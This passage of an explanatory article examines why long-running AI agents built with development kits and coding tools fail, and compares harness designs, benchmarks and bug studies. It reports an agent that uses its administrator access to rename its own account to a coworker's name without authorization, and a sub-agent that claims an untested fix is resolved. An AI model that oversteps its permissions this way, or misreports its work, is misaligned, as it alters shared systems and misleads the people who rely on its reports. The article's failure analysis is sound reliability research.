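# Reliability limits of long-running AI agents built with development kits and coding tools

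## Agents, harnesses and long runs

A software agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. Developers now give these agents jobs that last hours, days or weeks, such as building an application, migrating a codebase or handling part of an office's paperwork. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a move from single tool calls to persistent workspaces, where files, logs and permissions remain after each exchange. In a long job, an early mistake stays in the record, later steps build on it, and it can lead to actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

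### The Alex Turner run

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software company with its own code host, file store and chat program, and gave agents 175 office and programming tasks there. A language model played the agents' coworkers. In one task, the agent must ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the released log to trace an attempt at this task by Amazon Nova Pro, a 2024 model.

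The agent was logged in to the chat program as an administrator. According to the log, it opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. Xu and colleagues had described the agent as renaming another user. It then guessed web addresses for the repository and the company wiki and ran two web searches, but none of this worked. Next it opened a private message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its new name.

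This run is useful here because it is simple enough to analyze in detail, but one run by an old model is no evidence of how often agents fail.

### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the **agent loop** in Codex, OpenAI's family of coding agents. Software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for an action. If it returns a request, the software carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, and control passes back to the user.

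The request for an action is a **tool call**, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The software then executes it. Tools let the model read files, run commands and reach outside services. Without them, the model can only respond with text, according to documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The agent in the simulated company renamed its account through tool calls to a browser.

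Everything around the model is the **harness**. It builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores state and determines when to stop, check or retry. Wang and colleagues call the model and harness together the agent, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" only for the part that decides the next action. The harness affects the outcome under either definition. In the simulated company, the model received another prompt to continue after each "still waiting" message, and it gave the same answer 81 times. Codex's loop would have ended the turn at the first such message and returned control to a person. The model made the mistakes, but a harness with a rule against repeated idle turns would have shortened the wait.

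The **context window** is the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Codex sends the whole conversation so far with every call, so the prompt grows with each tool result, and Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls in a single turn could exhaust the window. The total text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about five million. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation by letting the provider reuse its work on the unchanged front part of the prompt, but it doesn't make the window larger.

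**Compaction** is the usual remedy. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that stands in for it, and the same agent carries on. In an early version the user had to start this by hand and the model wrote a plain summary; Codex now does it automatically. The danger is that the agent can no longer tell what the summary got wrong: Wang and colleagues point out that a summary which turns "not checked" into "verified" silently changes what the stored fact means. (A context reset is a sharper break, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty history and a written handoff from the old one.)

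An agent can also overlook a fact that is still in its context. In one case, the header of the message window showed Mike Chen's name, but the agent continued as if it had written to Alex. Larger context windows and better summaries don't help with this kind of error.

A **session** is the stored log of one agent's interaction, which a developer can use to resume a paused run. Chen and colleagues call one complete attempt at a task an "episode" and point out that an episode may span several sessions, while a single session may contain several episodes or none. A week-long migration will probably take many sessions, and something has to carry what the agent has learned and promised from each session to the next.

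A **sub-agent** is an agent with its own context window that does part of another agent's work. This keeps the details of the subtask out of the main agent's window but requires a handoff between the two. Xu and colleagues saw this handoff cause problems in OWL RolePlay, a harness whose main agent delegates web browsing to a sub-agent. The sub-agent often hit its step limit before it finished, and when the main agent sent it out again with a revised plan, it often failed to resume where it had left off. With both harnesses running GPT-4o, OWL RolePlay completed 4.0% of the tasks and the single-agent harness OpenHands completed 8.6%. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

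Handoffs can also turn an unverified claim into an accepted one. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which HyperAgent, a system where a planner directs several sub-agents, worked on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. One sub-agent ran a test script that opened an interactive window, so the only output was a message about a font cache. The sub-agent reported to the planner that the issue "has been resolved", but added at the end that the output above was just an example. Despite this caveat, the planner declared the fix tested and ended the task.

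### Development kits and coding-agent tools

Few developers write a harness from scratch. An **agent development kit**, such as Google's ADK or the Claude Agent SDK, is a software library of ready-made harness parts for building agents. A **coding-agent tool**, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a finished product that programmers use directly. Developers using a kit have to decide what the agent is for, which tools it gets and what happens when it goes wrong, while a coding-agent tool comes with most of those decisions already made.

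Development kits and coding tools overlap, because some kits expose the harness of an existing coding tool. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes a library for Python and TypeScript that provides the same tools, agent loop and context management as Claude Code. Both versions of the library include a copy of the Claude Code program, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Anthropic also offers a plain client library for developers who want to write the loop themselves, and hosted agents for those who don't want to run the loop or its storage. OpenAI likewise uses one harness for the command-line, cloud and editor versions of Codex.

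Evidence about a coding tool can apply to an office agent built with the matching kit, because both use the same code to run the agent loop and handle context. It applies less well where the developer has changed the tools, permissions or instructions, and developers building for office work usually change all three.

### How long is a long run?

People measure the length of a run in at least five ways, and the measures come apart easily.

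The length of an agent run is most often measured in steps, which can mean model calls, tool calls or actions. Token counts measure the text the model processes, and clock time is the time the user experiences. A run can also be measured by its external effects, which are changes outside the agent's own state, such as a sent message, a payment or a deleted file. Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task, so it doesn't depend on how long the agent takes.

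The Alex Turner run took many steps, at 98 actions, but little time. It had only two external effects, the renamed account and the message to the wrong person, and as Wang and colleagues observe, those two are what matter. Xu and colleagues didn't have the resources to compare agents with people, so it is unknown how long a person would take, but someone who knew the chat program would probably need minutes. By contrast, an agent that starts an overnight test suite and reads the result in the morning has run for nine hours in perhaps three steps. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, produces runs of more than 20 million tokens in which each decision is simple. RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks, sets time budgets of up to eight hours.

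The number of steps is also a flawed measure because failures add steps. Wang and colleagues separate the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. Xu and colleagues' benchmark results fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, averaged about 27 model calls per task and completed 30.3% of the tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 calls and completed 11.4%, partly because it got stuck in loops or wandered. Long runs in such data will fail more often, partly because failing runs take more steps.

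Human-equivalent time avoids this problem, which is partly why it is popular. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. This reduces a great deal to one number. Chen and colleagues also consider it still disputed whether results on timed benchmark tasks carry over to messier work.

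No threshold on any of these scales makes a run "long". Wang and colleagues propose calling a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. A **long-running agent** is an agent performing such a task. The 22-minute run qualifies because everything after the message to Mike Chen depended on a stored belief about whom the agent had asked. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing long context, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, with long-term memory, which is a system's ability to preserve information from one step or session to a later one. A model with a very large context window may still start every session without information from earlier ones, while a harness that summarizes aggressively can keep a long task going with a small window.

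### Capability and reliability

**Capability** means an agent succeeds at least some of the time, while **reliability** means it succeeds consistently enough for a user to count on it. An agent can be very capable but unreliable, and demonstrations tend to show capability.

Two statistics make the difference exact. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds; pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has made *n* attempts and succeeded in *c* of them, the estimates are

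$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 1/120, or about 99%, and its estimated chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 35/120, or about 29%. The same results support both the claim that the agent can do the task and the claim that it shouldn't be left to do it unsupervised three days in a row. A programmer who can easily identify and discard bad attempts cares about pass@3, while a firm whose agent sends invoices cares about pass^3.

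Both formulas assume that each attempt leaves the outside world unchanged. The Alex Turner run violates that assumption. Unless somebody resets the simulated company, the next agent to look up Alex Turner will find two entries with that name.

### Faults, errors and failures

Wang and colleagues apply to agents three terms that engineers of dependable computer systems have long distinguished. A **fault** is a candidate cause of trouble, an **error** is a deviation in state, and a **failure** is a violation of what the task specified. In the Alex Turner run, the fault was the decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. This was also the **first mistake**, the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. The errors were a false identity in a shared system and, later, the false belief that Alex had received a question. The failure was that the repository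 and server were missing and an account had been changed without authorization.

An agent can make an error without failing, for example when it notices and corrects a malformed tool call before it affects the result. It can also fail and still produce the wanted result. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is the outcome wanted, $I$ the conditions that must hold throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ the actions the agent may take and $B$ the budget. Completion requires only that $G$ holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action falls within $\mathcal{A}$ and that the conditions in $I$ hold wherever they apply. If the agent had happened to find the repository after renaming itself, it would have completed the task but broken the specification, and a benchmark that checked only the server's final state would have scored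 the run as a success. Wang and colleagues also recognize safe termination, where the agent stops or asks for help as the specification allows. The agent might have met that standard by sending a message that it couldn't find Alex Turner.

A **checkpoint** is a saved state that a run can return to after a crash or an error. Restoring one would have cleared the agent's false belief but left the account renamed. Wang and colleagues instead suggest forbidding directory changes in tasks that only need to read the directory, checking the recipient before a message is sent, and having the harness call for help after a set number of identical waiting turns. They haven't rerun the task with any of these safeguards.

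Vendors' documentation describes the parts of a harness, and mathematical models predict how failure should increase with run length under stated assumptions. Benchmarks, controlled experiments, step-by-step analyses of failed runs and recovery tests provide measurements under known conditions. Builders' reports and records from deployed agents cover longer, messier work, with much less control for other explanations of the results.

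## What development kits provide and how they compare

Development kits are good at keeping a long run going. They save its state, restart it after a crash and resume it when an external event occurs. Developers are still mostly responsible for making sure the agent does the right thing, though the kit makers' documentation can give the impression that the kit handles this.

### Google's onboarding agent

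*Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) uses Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) to build an agent that handles two weeks of paperwork for a new employee. The agent spends nearly all of that time waiting. It sends a welcome packet, waits for the employee to sign documents, arranges email and Slack accounts, waits for a laptop to arrive and sends a first-day schedule.

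The simplest such agent sends its whole history back to the model at every call, as Codex does. Saboo and Dong argue that this breaks down over days or weeks, as the model loses track of which step it is on, token costs rise, and after a long pause the model often hallucinates approvals that nobody gave. They give no measurements of these problems. They propose storing the agent's place in the workflow as separate data.

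The process has six steps: `START`, `WELCOME_SENT`, `DOCUMENTS_SIGNED`, `IT_PROVISIONED`, `HARDWARE_DELIVERED` and `COMPLETED`. ADK stores the current step in the session as `current_step`, along with the employee's details and a list of events the agent is waiting for. Each time the agent runs, ADK copies all of this into the model's instruction, which also describes what to do in that step. The model therefore receives the current step however long ago the last message was.

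Tools move the workflow forward. When the model calls `send_welcome_packet`, the function saves the employee's name, email address and start date, sets `current_step` to `WELCOME_SENT` and notes that a signature is pending. (The example function doesn't send any email. A developer who adds the email also has to deal with a crash between sending and saving, which can lead to a second packet.)

The saved step is useful only if it survives a restart, so the tutorial moves sessions from the server's memory into a database. This takes one configuration change and lets the server shut down while the employee reads the contract. The signing service reports a signature by calling a webhook, a web address that receives notifications from other systems. The webhook's handler then finds the session, sets `current_step` to `DOCUMENTS_SIGNED` and runs the agent again. ADK applies the new value before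 it calls the model.

The main agent, which Saboo and Dong call the coordinator, then hands over to a sub-agent, `it_agent`, whose only tool creates the accounts. The sub-agent updates the shared state and returns control.

### Does the state machine enforce the order?

In the code Saboo and Dong print, the order of steps appears only in the instruction to the model, which ends with a direction not to skip steps. They write that the agent can't skip a step "because the state machine enforces the sequence", but the "state machine" is a class with six text constants, and no code restricts which value may follow which.

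The coordinator can call any of its tools at any step, and `send_welcome_packet` changes the step without checking the current one. If the model calls it by mistake in the second week, the workflow returns to waiting for a signature. The instruction for `it_agent` is an even weaker safeguard, since it includes the current step but doesn't tell the sub-agent to refuse if the documents are unsigned. A premature handoff could therefore create accounts for someone who hasn't signed anything.

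The webhook has the same gap, which can cause a failure even if the model makes no mistake. If the signing service sends its notice twice and the second copy arrives after the accounts exist, the handler sets the step back to `DOCUMENTS_SIGNED`. The model is then instructed to have the accounts created again.

A few lines would enforce the order:

```python
STEPS = ["START", "WELCOME_SENT", "DOCUMENTS_SIGNED",
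         "IT_PROVISIONED", "HARDWARE_DELIVERED", "COMPLETED"]

def check_step(state, new_step):
    if STEPS.index(new_step) != STEPS.index(state["current_step"]) + 1:
        raise ValueError(f"{new_step} cannot follow {state['current_step']}")
```

`send_welcome_packet` would first call `check_step(state, "WELCOME_SENT")`. Every other tool that changes the step would make the matching call, and the webhook's handler would run the check on the stored session before waking the agent. Two notices arriving at the same time could still both pass the check, so a production version should check and write in a single database transaction.

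This sets the order of the steps but can't verify that a signature is real. The webhook as printed accepts any request with a valid user ID and session ID.

Saboo and Dong do test the order. In the test case they print, a user starts the onboarding, then asks to skip the signing and create the accounts right away. To pass, the agent must call no tools and reply that it is waiting for the employee to sign. This is a sensible test, but it only shows whether a model follows its prompt when a user asks in one way. If the check were in the code, a model that agreed to skip the signing still couldn't move the workflow ahead.

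Another test case simulates a 48-hour wait for the laptop by starting the session at `IT_PROVISIONED`. The agent should then check the delivery and send the schedule with the employee's details intact. Skipping the wait is reasonable for data in a database, which stays the same however long the wait is. But over two weeks the history grows, the server restarts, and the employee may move the start date, and the test doesn't cover these changes. Saboo and Dong don't report how often the agent passes either test.

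### What the model sees and what ADK stores

*Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) explains the design behind the tutorial. An ADK **session** stores every message, tool call, result and error as a separate record. It also has a scratchpad for variables such as `current_step`. The **working context** is the text ADK puts together for a single model call and then discards. It contains the instructions, a selection from the session and anything the agent has looked up. **Memory** holds information that should outlast the session, such as a user's preferences. The agent can search it with a tool, or ADK can search it automatically before a model call.

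Large files go into a separate artifact store, and the model gets only a name and a short summary of each file until it loads the contents. If a five-megabyte table were pasted into the conversation instead, every later call would include it.

This separation lets a developer change what the model reads without altering the record of what happened. It also lets the onboarding agent resume at the right step after a week, because the session stores the current step and ADK copies it into a fresh working context.

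ADK compacts a session after a set number of invocations. A model summarizes a stretch of older events, and ADK adds the summary to the session as a new event. ADK can then prune the events the summary covers. Developers who want to find errors later should probably keep the original events somewhere, because otherwise they can't check the summary against them after pruning.

An ADK agent can use a sub-agent in two ways, which differ in how much history the sub-agent receives. It can call the sub-agent like a function and give it only the instructions and files it needs. It can also transfer control, and the sub-agent then receives everything in the caller's working context unless the developer turns this off with the `include_contents` setting. The tutorial's `it_agent` keeps the default, so by Lin's description it also receives the coordinator's history. Saboo and Dong, however, recommend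 sub-agents partly because crowded prompts make models reason worse.

When control passes to a sub-agent, ADK also relabels earlier messages so the new agent doesn't treat another agent's actions as its own. This helps identify which agent made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. In the Matplotlib run described earlier, the planner could identify which sub-agent had reported the bug as fixed, but it still accepted the report.

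### The Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK gives developers more control over the loop. Anthropic defines a turn as one round in which the model calls tools and receives the results. A developer can limit the number of turns with `max_turns` and the cost, including spending by sub-agents, with `max_budget_usd`. Neither limit is on by default, so an agent with a vague task such as "improve this codebase" continues until the model stops calling tools. If a new message is waiting when the agent reaches the turn limit, the SDK starts on that message and resets the turn count, so the total can exceed `max_turns`.

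When the loop ends, the SDK returns a label such as `error_max_turns` or `success`. The label `success` means the model finished normally, by replying without a tool call. The agent that waited for Alex Turner would therefore have been labeled `success` at its first "still waiting" message. A program that reads only the label will treat an unfinished job like this as done.

**Hooks** are functions that the SDK runs at fixed points in the loop, such as before a tool call, after it or when the agent finishes. Developers can use them to enforce checks. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, and the model then receives the refusal as the tool's result. Such a hook would be a good way to check the order of the onboarding agent's steps. Hooks run in the developer's program and take up no room in the context window, so compaction can't remove them.

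When the context window is nearly full, the SDK automatically compacts the history into a summary. Anthropic writes that the summary keeps key decisions, but warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. It advises developers to put lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, a file whose contents go into every request, though the model can still break those rules. Developers can also use the file to specify what the summary should preserve, and use a hook to save the full transcript before compaction. Documentation can't establish how much compaction loses in practice, so that has to be tested in experiments.

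The `allowed_tools` setting lists the tools an agent may use without asking. Other tools remain available, subject to permission. In the default mode, the SDK denies any call that no rule covers unless the developer has supplied a function to approve it. Nobody is present to approve calls during an unattended run, so the developer has to decide in advance which ones to allow. Anthropic recommends the mode that skips nearly all approvals only for isolated environments.

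When a developer resumes a session by its ID, the SDK restores the earlier context, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. If someone has edited one of those files since, the agent still has the old version in its history. The SDK writes sessions to local disk first, so a developer must connect a separate store to resume on another machine.

Sub-agents in this SDK start with an empty conversation, and the parent receives only their final message. ADK does the opposite by default when control passes to a sub-agent. Any uncertainty that the sub-agent leaves out of its final message doesn't reach the parent.

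### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long runs and the failure that shaped it. In the original design, the session log, the harness and the environment where the agent ran code all shared one container, an isolated software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it froze, engineers struggled to find out why, because a bug in the harness and a lost network packet looked the same from outside. To investigate, they had to open the container, which often held a customer's data.

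The new design separates these parts:

- The session is a log that only grows, stored outside everything else. The harness writes each event to it as the run proceeds.
- The harness holds nothing that needs to survive a crash. If it fails, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event.
- The sandbox is where the agent runs code and edits files. The harness treats it as one more tool, so a dead sandbox shows up as a failed tool call. The model can then try again in a new sandbox.

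The separation also improves security. In the old design, the model's code ran in the same environment as the passwords and access tokens, so an attacker only had to trick the model into reading them. The sandbox can no longer access them.

The full log stays available after compaction. Anthropic points out that choosing what to drop from the context window means guessing what the agent will need later. Because the log is stored outside the window, the harness can fetch the events just before a particular action. This is an advantage over a design that prunes what it has summarized, although something still has to prompt the agent or harness to check the log.

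Anthropic reports only speed measurements. The median wait for the first token fell by about 60% because a session no longer has to set up a container before it starts. Anthropic gives no figures for how often runs recover from a crash or finish correctly afterwards. The design also provides no way to tell whether a command took effect before its sandbox died, so a retry may repeat the command's effects.

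Parts of a harness can also become unnecessary when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early, so the resets were no longer needed. Developers who reuse a kit's settings, or their own older ones, may be working around a problem that their current model doesn't have.

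The table below sets the three designs side by side.

| | Google ADK | Claude Agent SDK | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | Events and variables in a database of the developer's choice | Transcript on local disk, with an optional copy elsewhere | Log that only grows, outside the harness and sandbox |
| When the history gets long | A model summarizes older events in the session | A model summarizes older messages near the window's limit | The harness chooses what the model sees; the log keeps everything |
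| After a crash | The agent reads its saved step from the database | The developer's program resumes the session by ID | A new harness continues from the last event |
| What the developer must add | Checks on the order of steps, protection against repeated webhooks | Limits, permission rules, shared storage, a test of the result | A test of the result, protection against repeated actions |

None of these designs can determine whether the job is finished or whether an action is safe to repeat, because both depend on the job. An onboarding agent, for example, can safely look up a delivery many times but should create each email account only once.

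*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LangGraph as representing an agent's possible paths as a graph. A developer who builds the onboarding agent this way can write the permitted transitions between steps into the program instead of relying on the prompt, as the tutorial does, but still has to define those transitions correctly.

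### ADK Arena

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADK Arena*, tried to measure which of 51 Python kits produce better agents, since descriptions of features don't show this. They had language models write the agents because writing 51 sets by hand would take a great deal of work, and the results would partly reflect which kits the programmers already knew.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each write one agent for every combination of kit and benchmark, for a total of 408 attempts. In each attempt, the model had five minutes to read the kit's documentation and source code, write the agent and repair it after failed checks. The four benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software projects), τ²-bench (customer service conversations with tools), MCP-Atlas (tasks that need several outside tools) and Terminal-Bench (work at a command line), with 50 tasks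 from each. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, then ran all the finished agents.

Generation succeeded in 232 of the 408 attempts, or 57%. An attempt counted as a success if the agent's code compiled and used the kit, worked with a live model, and started on one real task without crashing. The agent didn't have to solve the task. Huang and colleagues report that the median kit resolved 32% of tasks, though elsewhere they describe the same figure as the median over pairs of kit and benchmark. The best result was 80%, reached on SWE-bench Verified by an agent built with Microsoft's Agent Framework and on τ²-bench by one built with Google's ADK.

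Scores depended heavily on the benchmark and on the model that wrote the agent. Among the agents that ran, the median score was 64% on τ²-bench, 39% on MCP-Atlas, 18% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on Terminal-Bench. Agents written by Opus 4.6 resolved 41% of tasks on average, with a median of 46%, while those written by GPT-5.4 averaged 22%, with a median of 8%. Results for four well-known kits show how large the differences can be. The figures are percentages of tasks resolved, and a dash means that the agent failed to run or that the study has no data for it.

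| Kit | Author | SWE-bench Verified | τ²-bench | MCP-Atlas | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | GPT-5.4 | 44 | – | – | 0 |
| Google ADK | Opus 4.6 | – | 80 | 42 | 52 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 74 | – | 10 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Opus 4.6 | 44 | 70 | – | 54 |
| LangGraph | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | – | 16 |
| LangGraph | Opus 4.6 | 26 | 66 | 46 | 36 |
| Anthropic SDK | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
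| Anthropic SDK | Opus 4.6 | – | 60 | – | – |

(Huang and colleagues call the last kit "Anthropic SDK" in one place and "Anthropic Agent SDK" in another, so it may be Anthropic's plain client library and not the Claude Agent SDK.)

This table is a poor basis for ranking the kits, because the scores depend heavily on what kind of agent each model built. GPT-5.4 often wrote an agent that called the model once and returned the answer, while Opus 4.6 more often set up the full loop, with tools and repeated turns. An agent that can't look at a file, edit it and run the tests has little chance of fixing a bug with any kit. On SWE-bench Verified, the LangGraph agent by GPT-5.4 read about 4,000 tokens per task and solved none of the tasks, while the one by Opus 4.6 read about 310,000 and solved 26%.

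Summed across the kits, 114 of GPT-5.4's 204 agents passed the checks, as did 118 of Opus 4.6's, so the two models were almost equally good at writing agents that start. The checks didn't catch the large gap in their ability to write agents that work. Neither model received any benchmark scores before its agent was final, whereas a human developer would presumably notice a score of zero and try again.

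Huang and colleagues never varied the model that runs the agent, so their data can't support their conclusion that the model that writes an agent matters more. The differences they found between the models that write agents may also partly reflect the coding tools, since GPT-5.4 worked through Codex and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code.

They also use the cost of writing an agent to measure how hard a kit is to use, and name the OpenAI Agents SDK among the cheapest. Writing an agent with it cost $1.15 with Opus 4.6 but $3.04 with GPT-5.4, close to the top of the range. The cost depends so much on which model writes the agent that we can't learn much about the kit from it.

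When models had only a kit's documentation, 28% of their attempts produced an agent that passed the checks and used the kit's own features. The share was 40% with only the source code and 33% with no reference material. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower share with documentation to its short examples, which the models tended to copy without adapting them to the task.

Huang and colleagues also ran five ready-made coding tools on the same tasks with the same small model. GitHub Copilot averaged 56% across the benchmarks, Claude Code 40.5% and Codex 39.5%. Many of the generated agents beat all five tools on a single benchmark, most often on τ²-bench, where no coding tool scored above 48%. On MCP-Atlas, the best agent built with the Agno kit resolved 68% of tasks against Copilot's 58%, using about a ninth as many input tokens. Some of that lead is probably luck, because it amounts to five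 tasks out of 50 and the 68% is the highest score among dozens of agents made for that benchmark alone.

The study provides little evidence about long runs. The five coding tools averaged between half a minute and 14 minutes per task, and the generated agents worked on the same tasks. Each generated agent is a single function that receives a task and returns an answer. No run pauses for a week, loses its server or resumes from a saved session, so the scores don't reflect the features that distinguish kits for long-running work, such as recovery.

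The findings apply more directly to how people now build agents. Saboo and Dong, for example, tell readers to have a coding agent write each piece of the onboarding system from a one-line prompt. ADK Arena suggests that an agent built this way can run without errors and still perform poorly.

### Bugs in the kits and in the agents built on them

Development kits have bugs of their own. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests from the public GitHub pages of AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, covering January 2023 to March 2026. To analyze causes, they drew 250 reports at random from each kit except MetaGPT, which had too few.

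The most common causes were wrong configuration (18.9%), misuse of the kit's functions (13.6%) and changes to those functions that broke existing code (12.0%). Faults in keeping long-term state (4.0%) and in passing context between agents (1.3%) clearly concern memory or handoffs. Errors in saving and loading structured data (10.6%) and problems with operations that run at the same time (5.7%) may also be relevant. The share that concerns state, memory or orchestration is therefore between 5% and 22%, depending on which of these categories it includes.

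The symptoms may matter more to someone running an agent overnight. In 76% of the sampled reports, the kit behaved incorrectly without crashing, for example by giving a wrong result or none. Crashes made up only 5.5%, compared with 51.4% in an earlier study of deep learning frameworks. Unlike a crash, which stops the run and can trigger a restart, a wrong value in the saved state carries over to the next step. The 76% figure is somewhat uncertain because the five annotators agreed less on symptoms than on anything else they labeled.

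In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in the agents that developers build, excluding bugs in the kits' own repositories. They labeled 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Faulty program logic was the largest category, at 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Forgetting earlier turns accounted for only 1.6% on Stack Overflow and 0.5% on GitHub, and endless loops for 0.9% and 0.5%.

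Crashes, however, made up 60.6% of the Stack Overflow cases and 47.0% of those on GitHub. These shares are far higher than the 5.5% that Zhu and colleagues found, and the different subject does not seem to explain the whole gap. Part of the reason is probably that a developer whose program stops with an error message knows to ask about it, while one whose agent returned a wrong answer without an error may not notice. Posts on Stack Overflow also peaked in 2023, when most people were still getting their first agents to run.

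Wang, Xu and colleagues found much higher shares for the problems of long runs in 8,710 discussion threads from 1,575 agent projects, up to July 2025. Trouble deciding when a task should end, including infinite loops, accounted for 25.6% of the reported challenges. Performance problems, which they describe as lost context, lost dialogue history and faulty memory management, accounted for another 25%. These shares may be higher because discussions cover design difficulties that never become bug reports.

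These shares aren't failure rates, because the studies lack data on how many runs succeeded. A category may be rare because few developers ran agents long enough to encounter it. Feature requests offer some indirect evidence of demand. Of those in Zhu and colleagues' collection, 18.5% were for better ways to organize agents and workflows, and 6.8% were for better storage of memory or state.

Two other studies examine narrower sets of bugs. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers only reports that led to a fix in a kit's core code, so it excludes user mistakes and unfixed bugs. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) selects bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI that appear only after a particular response from the model. These bugs should matter more in longer runs, because each extra model call is another chance to trigger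 one.

Updates are another risk for runs that last weeks. Islam and colleagues note that LlamaIndex, a popular kit, released more than 140 versions in 2024, or more than two a week. Huang and colleagues found that only 35% of the dependencies declared by the 51 kits they studied are pinned to an exact version, so an update to another library can change a kit's behavior even if the kit itself hasn't changed. An onboarding agent that pauses on one version may resume on another and have to load a session saved by older code. Keeping each run on the versions it started with avoids this, but the run then gets no bug fixes until it ends.

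## Models of how failure grows with the length of a run

A longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and simple probability models estimate how quickly the risk of failure grows. These models leave out most of what happens in a real run, and Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. The models are useful as baselines because researchers can check each model's predictions.

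### Compounding errors

The simplest model assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the run. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(n) = p^n.$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the success rate of a run falls to 50% at $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. That is 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step allows a run about ten times longer at the same success rate. An agent that converts 500 files in a migration, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, will finish without a mistake in fewer than 1% of runs. At 99.9% per file, it will finish without a mistake in about 61% of runs.

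Improvements compound under this formula just as errors do, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, though people often cite the formula as bad news. Raising $p$ from 98.9% to 99.5% doubles the length of run an agent can complete with 50% success, from 64 steps to 128, and raising it to only 99.7% doubles the length again, to 256. A single-step benchmark would show progress slowing down while the length of run the agent could manage kept doubling.

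Researchers can check whether accuracy stays constant during a run by scoring every step and comparing early steps with late ones, as long as the late steps are no harder. The assumption that one mistake ruins the run is too strict for most work, since an agent can often fix the code after a test fails.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures the length of a task in human-equivalent time instead of steps. The data came from METR, a research organization that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated their time horizons. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant **hazard**, which is the rate at which it fails at any point in a task, given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard is $\lambda$ per minute of human time, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

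$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50} = \ln 2/\lambda$ is the agent's half-life, the same thing as its 50% time horizon. It makes no difference how one divides up the work: a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

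The time horizon at any success rate $q$ is $T_q = -\ln q/\lambda$. Dividing one horizon by another cancels $\lambda$, which gives

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

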